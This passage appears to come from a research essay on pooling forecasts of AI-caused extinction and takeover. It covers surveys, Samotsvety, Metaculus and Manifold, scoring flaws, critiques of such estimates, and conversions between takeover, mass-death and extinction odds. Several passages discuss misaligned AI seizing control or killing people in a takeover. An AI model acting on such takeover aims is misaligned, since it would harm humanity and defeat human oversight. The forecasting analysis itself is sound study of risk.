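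The group's opinion could still be inaccurate. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and they see the wide disagreement and the effect of question wording on answers as signs of poor accuracy. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be quite good. Averaging works when people's mistakes are independent and cancel out, but if most AI researchers share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them won't correct the resulting error.

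The researchers' shorter-run predictions offer a partial test because they can be compared with events. The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with about 250 people answering for each, and the survey's combined forecast gave several of these at least a 50% chance by 2028. But if short-run accuracy is as unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk as it was in the XPT, accurate forecasts on the 39 tasks would only weakly support the 5%.

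## Forecasting teams and public platforms

Samotsvety, a private forecasting group, chose most of its members for how well they had predicted other events, whereas AI Impacts chose its respondents for what they had published. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team of three on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site now called INFER. They then invited people with strong records there, on Good Judgment Open or on Metaculus. A few members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety acknowledges that some members joined through social connections, which tilts the group towards effective altruism.

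Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places on CSET-Foretell in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). Sempere and Lawsen (2021), one of whom co-founded Samotsvety, proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rules on CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open sometimes gave forecasters a better expected score for entering a much higher probability than they believed. But the other teams faced the same rule, so a lead that large probably reflects skill.

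### The 25% from 2022

In September 2022 Lifland surveyed the members about AI, and 11 answered. Their pooled probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 was 25%. In a takeover, AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend gain lasting control over humanity. People might survive that, so the figure needs to be converted to a probability of extinction before it is pooled with extinction estimates. It is also conditional on no other catastrophe striking before anyone builds AI capable of strategic planning.

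The answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the lowest and the highest and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine. Dropping them made little difference, because one very low and one very high answer largely cancel out. The nine pool to odds of 1/3, and 3% and 91.5% correspond to odds of 0.031 and 10.8, so putting them back gives

$$\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{9} \times 0.031 \times 10.8\right)^{1/11} \approx 0.37$$

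or a probability of 27%.

Because readers might suspect that the group was repeating its own movement's worries, Lifland also pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined, and got 14%. If he dropped the highest and lowest here too, that figure comes from three forecasts. Assuming that dropping them made little difference, the pooled forecast of the other six members must have been roughly 42%.

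The five gave an 86% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world economy, by 2100, compared with 81% for the whole group. They disagreed more with their colleagues about what would happen afterwards. A broader question asked for the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and they gave 23% while the whole group gave 38%. AGI here meant AI with effects as profound as those of cheap machines that can replace all human labour.

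Most members had read, or at least skimmed, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. That is far more preparation than a survey respondent who spends a minute on the question. But Lifland published the numbers without reasons, so an outsider can't tell why one person gave 3% and another 91.5%.

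The 25% estimate is more than four years old and predates ChatGPT. The group's forecast of when AGI would arrive changed soon afterwards. In September 2022, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that by January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance by 2030, though the two exercises may have defined AGI differently. A post from October 2024 still refers readers to the 2022 figures for AI risk.

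### A million deaths in a year

That post reports a different exercise. Seven members estimated the chance that each of various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Six answered for AI, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and Samotsvety reports a pool of about 10%. The individual answers are public, so anyone can try other rules on them:

| Rule | Result |
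|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |
| The same, without the lowest and highest answers | 11.0% |
| Median | 13.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |

The drop from 25% to 10% doesn't mean that the group became less worried, because only four of the seven had taken part in 2022. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and deaths in wars fought with AI could count towards it. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it came and 20% if it didn't, which works out at 40% overall. Another reported wavering between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric average, which would be 2%, one of the six answers.

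### A team of AI models

The newest forecasting team has no human members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the unweighted median of four leading AI models' forecasts. On 10 September 2026 the median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute compares these figures with an overall estimate from LEAP's experts, who gave a similar event 5% by 2100. (That is within the range of 4% to 8% calculated earlier from their answers for slow and rapid progress.)

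A model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, which is a reason to take the dashboard seriously. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that good forecasters, human or artificial, usually succeed but do not when predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one.

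### How Metaculus makes its figure

Anyone can open a Metaculus account, choose a question and enter a probability, and nobody stakes money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, users take part for leaderboards, prizes and medals, but mainly because they want to be right and to contribute to a public resource.

The site's main figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest (*N*). The *n*th forecast then gets a weight proportional to

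$$w(n) = e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With this formula, about √*N* new or revised forecasts are enough to move the result substantially. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest 58 or so carry half the weight, so a platform's large number of forecasters is a poor guide to how many people determine its figure.

Metaculus also automatically withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, unless the user reaffirms them. On a question that runs from 2017 to 2100, that is about eight years.

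Until November 2024 the site also maintained a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. According to Metaculus's own analysis of its AI questions, the site then moved this figure further from 50% to compensate for systematic biases in human judgement. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108, so the weighting and adjustment made almost no difference.

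### Extinction, near-extinction and AI

Some of the site's long-range figures are hard to reconcile. In 2025 the Community Prediction for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 0.3%. Another set of questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by the same date, or 3.66% when predictions were weighted by track record.

These higher figures come from the Ragnarök series, which a user called Tamay started in 2018. Users estimate the chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within five years, the chance that each possible cause would be responsible for such a fall, and the chance that a catastrophe of each kind would kill 95%. Multiplying the three probabilities for each cause and adding the results gives the chance of near-extinction.

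The figures can all be right, since a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. But a 0.3% chance of extinction and a 12.16% chance of such a collapse imply that only about one collapse in 40 ends in extinction. If the chance of collapse is 3.66%, it is one in 12. When 44 users answered almost exactly this question, about extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, they gave 22%. At that rate, the overall chance of extinction should have been between 0.8% and 2.7%.

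By October 2025 the extinction question, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), had reached 1%, with about 1,800 forecasters. At an earlier point when Metaculus also showed 1%, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%. The AI branch of the Ragnarök series moved much further:

| Ragnarök question | October 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% in five years | 30% | 35% |
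| AI is the cause of such a catastrophe | 37% | 27% |
| An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% | 68% | 22% |
| All three | 7.5% | 2.1% |

The 27% may date from a different month, but keeping that row at 37% would raise the product only to 2.8%. If 22% of these collapses end in extinction, the 2025 column implies about a 0.5% chance of extinction by AI, which is consistent with the 1% for all causes. The 2024 column implies 1.7%, which exceeds that total.

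Nearly all of the change comes from the third row. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* was at 68% on that question with 226 forecasters and at 45% with 241, when the middle half of the answers on Metaculus ranged from 13% to 86%. With opinion that divided, 15 more forecasters can move the median a long way. By August 2025, Tamay's page showed 22% for the 10% question.

Other AI questions on the site have much higher forecasts. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on …* (2022) gives a 50% probability of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. Any weighted average of these is at least 15%. Someone could accept both these forecasts and a 1% chance of extinction if they thought that nearly all AI catastrophes leave survivors, or that AGI is very unlikely this century,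 but it is more likely that different people answered the two questions.

Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* has a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters. The site's figure is the median, so a meta-pool that used it would include an estimate about one-thirteenth of the mean.

### Scores that nobody collects

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* and enters *p*, the expected score is

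$$q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected score is highest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls such a rule proper. But nobody receives a score after human extinction, so only the second term is left, and it is highest at *p* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and enters 10% would score −0.105 if humanity survives, but could score −0.001 by entering 0.1%.

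Users have joked about exploiting this, though some may have been serious. One reply is that hardly anyone would bother. A forum user guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given forecaster is alive then and a 15% chance that a surviving forecaster would still care, which multiply to about one in 10,000. Such low odds make deliberate cheating for points unlikely, but they also shrink the expected reward for careful work by the same amount.

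Accurate forecasts of rare events earn little reward even when they are eventually scored. Sempere and Lawsen consider a crowd at 5% and a forecaster who knows for certain that the event won't happen. Entering 0% earns a relative score of −0.00125, where lower is better. Good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or better, so answering correctly would worsen their average. One of the two also thought that, under the points system Metaculus used at the time, a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. Metaculus has since replaced those points, but a forecaster with no strong view on extinction still has little reason to do more than enter a probability near the crowd's.

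Reputation can partly fill the gap, because people can judge an argument now without waiting for 2100. This works best for forecasters who explain their reasoning. The extinction question has about 1,800 forecasters and 371 comments, so more than three-quarters of the forecasters have given no reasons there.

Nearer deadlines help if the event would leave survivors who can check the forecast. Samotsvety's question about a million deaths, for example, will have an answer by 2034. For extinction itself, a nearer deadline makes the problem worse, because a forecaster who enters 0% for 2030 can expect to be alive to benefit from the points.

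### Markets

Prediction markets replace the score with a payout, but an extinction contract has the same defect. However likely extinction is, a "yes" share is worthless to its owner because it pays only when nobody can spend the money. A "no" share pays in every outcome where its owner is alive to collect, so its price mainly reflects how long the owner must wait for the money. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 2100 is worth about 5 or 6 cents today, even to a buyer who is certain that humanity will survive. As Alexander notes in a discussion of other questions, markets need observable events that allow somebody to pay the winners. Using real money instead of play money would therefore not make the contract's price more informative.

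One play-money market is designed to avoid this problem by paying out only if people survive. In *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct …*, the organiser promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100. The poll will ask what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. One user asked how the market should resolve if the organiser has died by then. The price was 38%, well above any extinction figure on Metaculus, but few people had traded. Traders were also betting on the opinions of people who will know that humanity survived, which could make the risk look smaller in hindsight.

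## Attempts to combine the sources, and refusals to

Many people have collected estimates of AI risk, and some have compared them. Very few have published a rule for combining several sources into one figure, and some writers argue against combining them.

### Collections

In 2020 a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, put every estimate of such risks he knew of into a public database. He had noticed that people kept citing the same source, an informal poll of apparently only 13 people at a 2008 conference. He thought the poll had helped shape major decisions, including his own choice of career, and he expected people to repeat Toby Ord's new estimates in the same way for another dozen years.

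Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion. The review, which first appeared in 2020, warns that researchers often keep citing estimates from badly applied methods when better ones exist. A meta-pool of the best-known figures would have the same problem, since a figure can be well known simply because people keep repeating it.

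Beard and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated ways of weighting experts would help much. Roger Cooke's method is to ask experts questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. It has done better than simple averaging in several studies, but nobody can test experts on human extinction, and there is no obvious way to tell how far skill at short-term predictions carries over. Another method is to ask experts the same question twice, two years apart, and give more weight to those who answer consistently. This reduces the weight of people who were guessing, but also of people who changed their answers because they had learned something.

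Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had proposed something closer to a meta-pool, in which a panel of experts would see the results of every method and then give an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blur quite different approaches and could introduce bias. They prefer more structured discussion, in which experts answer, read one another's reasons and answer again. The XPT has since used a version of this on AI, and its two groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

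PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a public list of estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. The list mixes individuals, such as Elon Musk and the head of Anthropic, with groups, such as the XPT's superforecasters and the thousands of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. PauseAI warns that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon.

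### Side by side

Hadshar's write-up of the XPT's AI results puts the tournament's figures next to earlier ones, with footnotes on what each of them measured:

| Estimate | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 |
| 2008 conference poll | 5% | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 |
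| Metaculus | 1.9% | AI failure kills over 95% of people | 2100 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 5% | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 2070 |
| Future Fund, a grant-maker | 5.8% | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential | 2070 |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 2120 |
| James Fodor, a critic of Ord | 0.0005% | Existential catastrophe | 2120 |

The 2008 poll is still included, although its organizers told readers to treat its results with skepticism. Hadshar's team inferred the 5.8%, which the Future Fund never published, from other figures by assuming that the chance of AGI rises linearly between 2043 and 2100.

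The write-up does not merge these eight figures. Only three of them are about extinction, so averaging them does not estimate the chance of any particular event. Averaging all eight without regard to the footnotes gives an arithmetic mean of 3.9% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.1%. Leaving out Fodor, who is one person, changes these to 4.4% and 3.2%.

Hadshar's figures also show proportionally greater disagreement for earlier deadlines. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The choice of pooling rule would therefore affect a combined estimate for 2030 far more than one for 2100.

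A forum post from 2026 compares the medians of more groups, including the public and specialists in existential risk, but also does not pool them, on the grounds that no group has complete expertise. It notes that any pool of published figures would underrepresent prominent sceptics, who seldom give a number and seem never to have been surveyed as a group. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, says only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. The post's guess, based on such remarks, is that a typical sceptic would put the probability at one in a million or less.

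A set of slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, proposes a regularly updated database that sorts estimates by event, converts them to a few common quantities and perhaps weights them. The worked example is nuclear war, not AI. The slides also list ways such a database might do harm: people could anchor on one number or treat estimates as independent when they aren't, and off-the-cuff guesses by "random bloggers and cranks" could come to look respectable.

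### A rule written for a bet

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, did write down a rule for merging surveys. He needed one to settle a play-money bet, Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* (Manifold is a site where users trade on predictions). He promised to take the mean of all surveys during 2025 that had no major methodological problems, weighted by sample size. If survey *k* has *n*ₖ respondents and a result of *m*ₖ, the answer is

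$$M = \frac{n_1 m_1 + n_2 m_2 + \dots + n_K m_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

When every *m*ₖ is a mean, this formula gives the mean of all the individual answers, even if the surveys differ in size. When every *m*ₖ is a median, the result may not be the median of all the answers. The survey question had to be about extinction caused by AI. Discussion or a vote in the comments would decide which surveys were sound, and the voters could include traders who had bet on the answer.

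In January 2026 Gao had only his own survey of 21 people at ICLR, a large AI conference, which gave a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. He said he would settle the bet with that result unless somebody pointed out another survey within a few weeks. With one survey the weights cancel, so the rule for combining surveys would return the mean of those 21 answers. If the answers were as spread out as the Summit's, that mean has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. One person answering 90% instead of 10% would raise the mean by almost four points.

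Gao's small ICLR sample may still have been fairly representative. In *My hobby*, he describes stopping random people at an earlier conference, NeurIPS 2024, to ask what AGI stands for, and most agreed to answer. If he found his ICLR respondents in the same way, his result may suffer less from refusals than AI Impacts' survey, where only 15% of the people emailed responded. But he reports the ICLR figures in a single line and doesn't give the wording of the question.

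The rule also left several matters open, and they affect the answer:

| Reading of the rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Gao's survey alone, using its median | 10% |
| Gao's survey alone, using its mean | 18.7% |
| Adding AI Impacts' question with a 100-year deadline | 14.5% |
| Adding its question on AI advances, with no deadline | 16.2% |
| Adding its question on losing control of AI | 19.4% |

The original description did not say whether to use each survey's mean or its median. It gave the current figure as "around 5-10%", and a commenter pointed out that those were medians. Gao chose means only in January 2026, when he already had both results. He explained that a weighted mean of medians would be "kind of weird". That is fair, but a trader who had started from 5–10% would have been badly misled.

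The last three rows depend on what "during the year of 2025" means. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in 2023, but Grace and colleagues published them in a journal in October 2025. If publication counts, the 655 people who answered the question with a deadline would get 97% of the weight. A strict reader would exclude them anyway, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But the 5–10% in Gao's description came from an earlier wave of the same survey, which asked the same kind of question.

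Gao also did not define an AI researcher. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, of whom 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. If a group like that had qualified, it would have had 95% of the weight when combined with Gao's group of 21.

A second bet, Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, avoids combining sources. It was to use only the most recent survey at a major AI conference by June 2025, so the result depends on whichever survey came last. One commenter brought up a poor candidate, an informal poll in an AI safety channel at NeurIPS 2023. The poll drew 58 responses in bands of about 20 percentage points, and averaging the midpoints gave 32%. About half the respondents chose the lowest band, 0–20%, and the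 calculation counts each of them as 10%. If they meant something near zero, as the commenter suspected, the average falls to about 27%. The bet was also on the median, which can't be calculated precisely from the bands.

### Reasons to refuse

A forum user wrote in 2025 that he wanted a pooled estimate of existential risk as reliable as the forecasts he usually accepts from Metaculus or prediction markets, but had found none he trusted. On this subject he was unimpressed by the XPT, where neither side persuaded the other, and by Metaculus, where the forecasts contradicted each other. He distrusted the AI Impacts survey because small changes in wording produced very different answers. For example, its respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2047, but to be able to do every job only by 2116.

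He then gave his own estimate, a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and called it poorly thought out. He suspected that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem, but admitted that this might be bias. A sceptic could dismiss the high estimates just as easily, and each side would then keep only the sources it already agreed with.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the estimates themselves. They see only three ways to persuade a doubter that a probability is right. An inductive estimate relies on past cases, such as an insurer's records of accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI extinction or anything close to it. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones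 and use physics to work out the damage. Nobody has such a model for technological progress or for governments' response to it. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses.

Using the same model wouldn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two papers that used the same simple model of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic and reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

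Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecast different events. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. The 1% floor affects only one event in a hundred and barely worsens the score even then, so luck has a much larger effect on the scores. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks.

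This conclusion is too strong. If both people forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them, so most of the luck cancels out. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. There is also a simpler check. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the chance of that result under their own forecasts is

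$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

so they are probably overestimating. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is whether such a record would mean anything for AI extinction. They say that if a forecaster who was excellent at elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the election record would be no reason to believe it.

They argue that averaging forecasts won't remove errors that most forecasters share, and that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined numbers. But they add that anyone who does use the XPT should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, which is already a partial weighting of the sources.

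Shendruk (2026) says in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining expert predictions means "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". That is correct if the inputs contain no information, because no pooling rule can add any. If each input contains a little information and their errors differ, the combined estimate can be more accurate than most of them. Shendruk's argument therefore depends on whether forecasters know anything about the subject. Their wide disagreement doesn't settle that, because some of them could still be nearly right.

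Her article also misstates a deadline. It quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the risk above 10% "within the next decade", but a few paragraphs later gives this as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. A pool of estimates taken from news articles would contain many such mistakes.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, objects for a different reason, which would apply even if the inputs were good. He thinks the average risk, if there is such a thing, is of academic interest but doesn't help anyone design a strategy, and that funders should try to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, the average is 20.5%, but a plan designed for that average may suit neither world. This is a good reason to publish the spread along with the pooled estimate, but a weaker reason not to pool at all, since people must make some decisions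 before anyone learns which world they are in.

### Decisions without a number

The usual reply to the refusals is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Beard and colleagues hold that setting priorities among risks, and accepting more of one risk to reduce another, require numbers. Suppose a policy would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of extinction but cost *C* lives, perhaps by delaying new medicines. If extinction would kill *L* people, the policy saves lives on average when the probability of extinction *p* is above

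$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}$$

If the policy would cause one million deaths and remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold for a population of eight billion is 0.125%. A government that accepts those figures, wants to save as many lives as possible and still rejects the policy is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

In this example, most of the disagreement among the sources doesn't affect the decision. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and a specialist's 25% all support the policy, and only an estimate like the 0.088% of the XPT's best-scoring superforecasters counts against it. Whoever decides only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold, and doesn't need a precise combined estimate. If the threshold were 2%, the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates would support opposite decisions, and someone would have to choose between them or combine them.

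Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because the stakes can outweigh everything else. If *L* includes all the people who might ever be born, the threshold falls almost to zero and the formula would justify nearly any sacrifice. They also object, on grounds the formula doesn't address, that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It needs reasons it can explain in public, and they don't think a forecaster's number is such a reason. But the same principle also counts against inaction, which exposes people to a risk on the basis of a belief that AI is safe enough, and reasonable people reject that belief too.

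They propose adopting policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the blog AI Snake Oil, which published the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. In the formula, if restrictions increase the risk, *r* is negative and no value of *p* would justify them. A better estimate of extinction risk would therefore not resolve this part of the dispute, which is about what restrictions would do.

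Another reader raised a problem with *p*. The formula requires the risk without the policy, but a respondent who answers 3% may already have assumed that governments will adopt it. With an asteroid, one can ask how likely the impact is if nobody does anything. There is no obvious "do nothing" case for AI, since it exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

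Some people try to avoid estimating the total risk by looking only at the change in risk. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. If the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, this calculation doesn't require the total risk. But the total determines how hard the reduction would be to achieve. Mathematicians would have to remove more than a quarter of a 0.38% risk, but only one part in 250 of a 25% risk.

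Without a public pooled estimate, people still combine opinions privately, and their choice of method can affect the result more than the evidence does. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, one forecaster starts from an "inside view" of 42.22%, based on the arguments alone, and adjusts it to an all-things-considered estimate of 17.42%. The forecaster's earlier method had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. The forecaster says most of the rise in the final estimate since then came from changing the method, not from events in AI. Another forum user reports finding the arguments for high risk fairly persuasive but lowering their estimate to about 5%. The same user noticed that if enough people discount high estimates in this way, those who hold them have a reason to exaggerate.

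## Matching different events and deadlines

A pool needs inputs that all estimate the chance of the same event by the same date, and the published figures don't. Harmonising them means converting each into an estimate of one common event. The natural target is the XPT's question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because it fixes the event, the cause and the deadline and sets no condition. Every other source differs from it in at least one of these:

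| Source | Event | Cause | Deadline | Condition | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters; AI experts | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | None | 0.38%; 3% |
| XPT follow-up survey, same groups | Extinction, undefined | Any | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 1%; 6% |
| Sceptics; concerned participants | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | AI | 2100 | None | 0.12%; 20% |
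| LEAP experts | Over a tenth of humanity killed within five years | AI | 2100 | Slow; rapid progress to 2030 | 2%; 10% |
| AI Impacts, 100-year question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI | About 2123 | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, long-run outcomes | Extremely bad outcome | High-level machine intelligence | None | Such machines exist | 5% |
| 2021 survey of specialists | Future drastically less valuable | AI defying its deployers' wishes | None | None | 30% |
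| 2026 Summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | None | 25% |
| Samotsvety, takeover | AI takeover | Misaligned AI | 2100 | No earlier catastrophe | 25% |
| Samotsvety, catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Metaculus, extinction | Extinction | Any | 2100 | None | 1% |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series | Population falls by over 95% | AI | 2100 | None | 2.1% |

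Some rows are closer to the target than they look. In the project with sceptics and concerned participants, "unrecoverable collapse" meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Few futures that met this definition would differ much from extinction.

### Which events contain which

If AI causes extinction, then extinction has happened from some cause, and AI has caused an existential catastrophe. AI has also caused mass death as the XPT and LEAP define it. A population of eight billion that shrank by just under 10% every five years would still number about 1.7 billion in 2100, so nobody gets from eight billion to 5,000 by then without at least one much steeper fall. For anyone whose answers are consistent, therefore,

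$$P(\text{AI extinction}) \le \min\{P(\text{any extinction}),\ P(\text{AI existential catastrophe}),\ P(\text{AI mass death})\}$$

where all four have the same deadline. If every member of a group obeys this rule, the group's medians obey it too. The rule doesn't carry over from one group to another. Metaculus users' 1% for extinction from any cause puts no ceiling on the XPT experts' 3% for AI alone, and just means that the two groups disagree.

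Takeover doesn't fit into the chain, because AI could seize control and leave most people alive, or a terrorist could kill nearly everyone with a virus that AI helped to design, without any takeover. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has given separate figures for the two events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports them as a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Given these figures, the chance of a takeover that most people survive could be anything from 2% to 22%. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and still distinguished between the two events. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment,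 and says that most people "could" then die.

People often blur these distinctions when they talk about "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). One reader of a forum discussion was surprised to learn that anybody counted futures with survivors, because they had always assumed that losing control would lead to extinction anyway.

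If one event includes another, the probability of each bounds the other's, but the bounds can be very loose. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, set starting probabilities using groups of past events that extinction or takeover by superhuman AI might resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out far above the odds of extinction. Existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two, but this ordering doesn't determine where.

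The XPT allows a more direct look at how far a ceiling can be from the figure below it, because the same two groups forecast both mass death and extinction for three dates. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Group and deadline | AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
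| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

No single ratio converts between the two events. Extinction's share of the risk depends on who is answering and rises with the deadline, presumably because killing everybody takes a more capable AI than killing a tenth of humanity. Participants who doubted extinction often argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. One team pointed out that the Sahara alone has about two million inhabitants, 400 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that humans need or alter the environment, for example by cooling the planet, which would affect remote people too.

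Applying the shares for 2100 turns the rough 4% to 8% chance of mass death implied by LEAP's experts into a 0.7% to 2% chance of extinction. However, each share is a ratio of two medians, which only approximates what a typical person thinks, and other groups would give quite different ratios. In the 2008 conference poll, for example, the median was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it killing everyone.

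### From takeover to extinction

Anyone who wants to use Samotsvety's 25% in a pool of extinction estimates needs the chance of extinction given takeover:

$$P(\text{AI extinction}) = P(\text{takeover}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{takeover}) + P(\text{AI extinction without takeover})$$

The group published no figure for the second factor, so it has to come from another source. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation but has only about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. A writer who disagreed gave a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. If those two outcomes cover all takeovers, as the writer's arithmetic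 implies, about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or something close to it.

| Chance of extinction given takeover | 25% takeover risk becomes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% |
| 78% | 19.5% |

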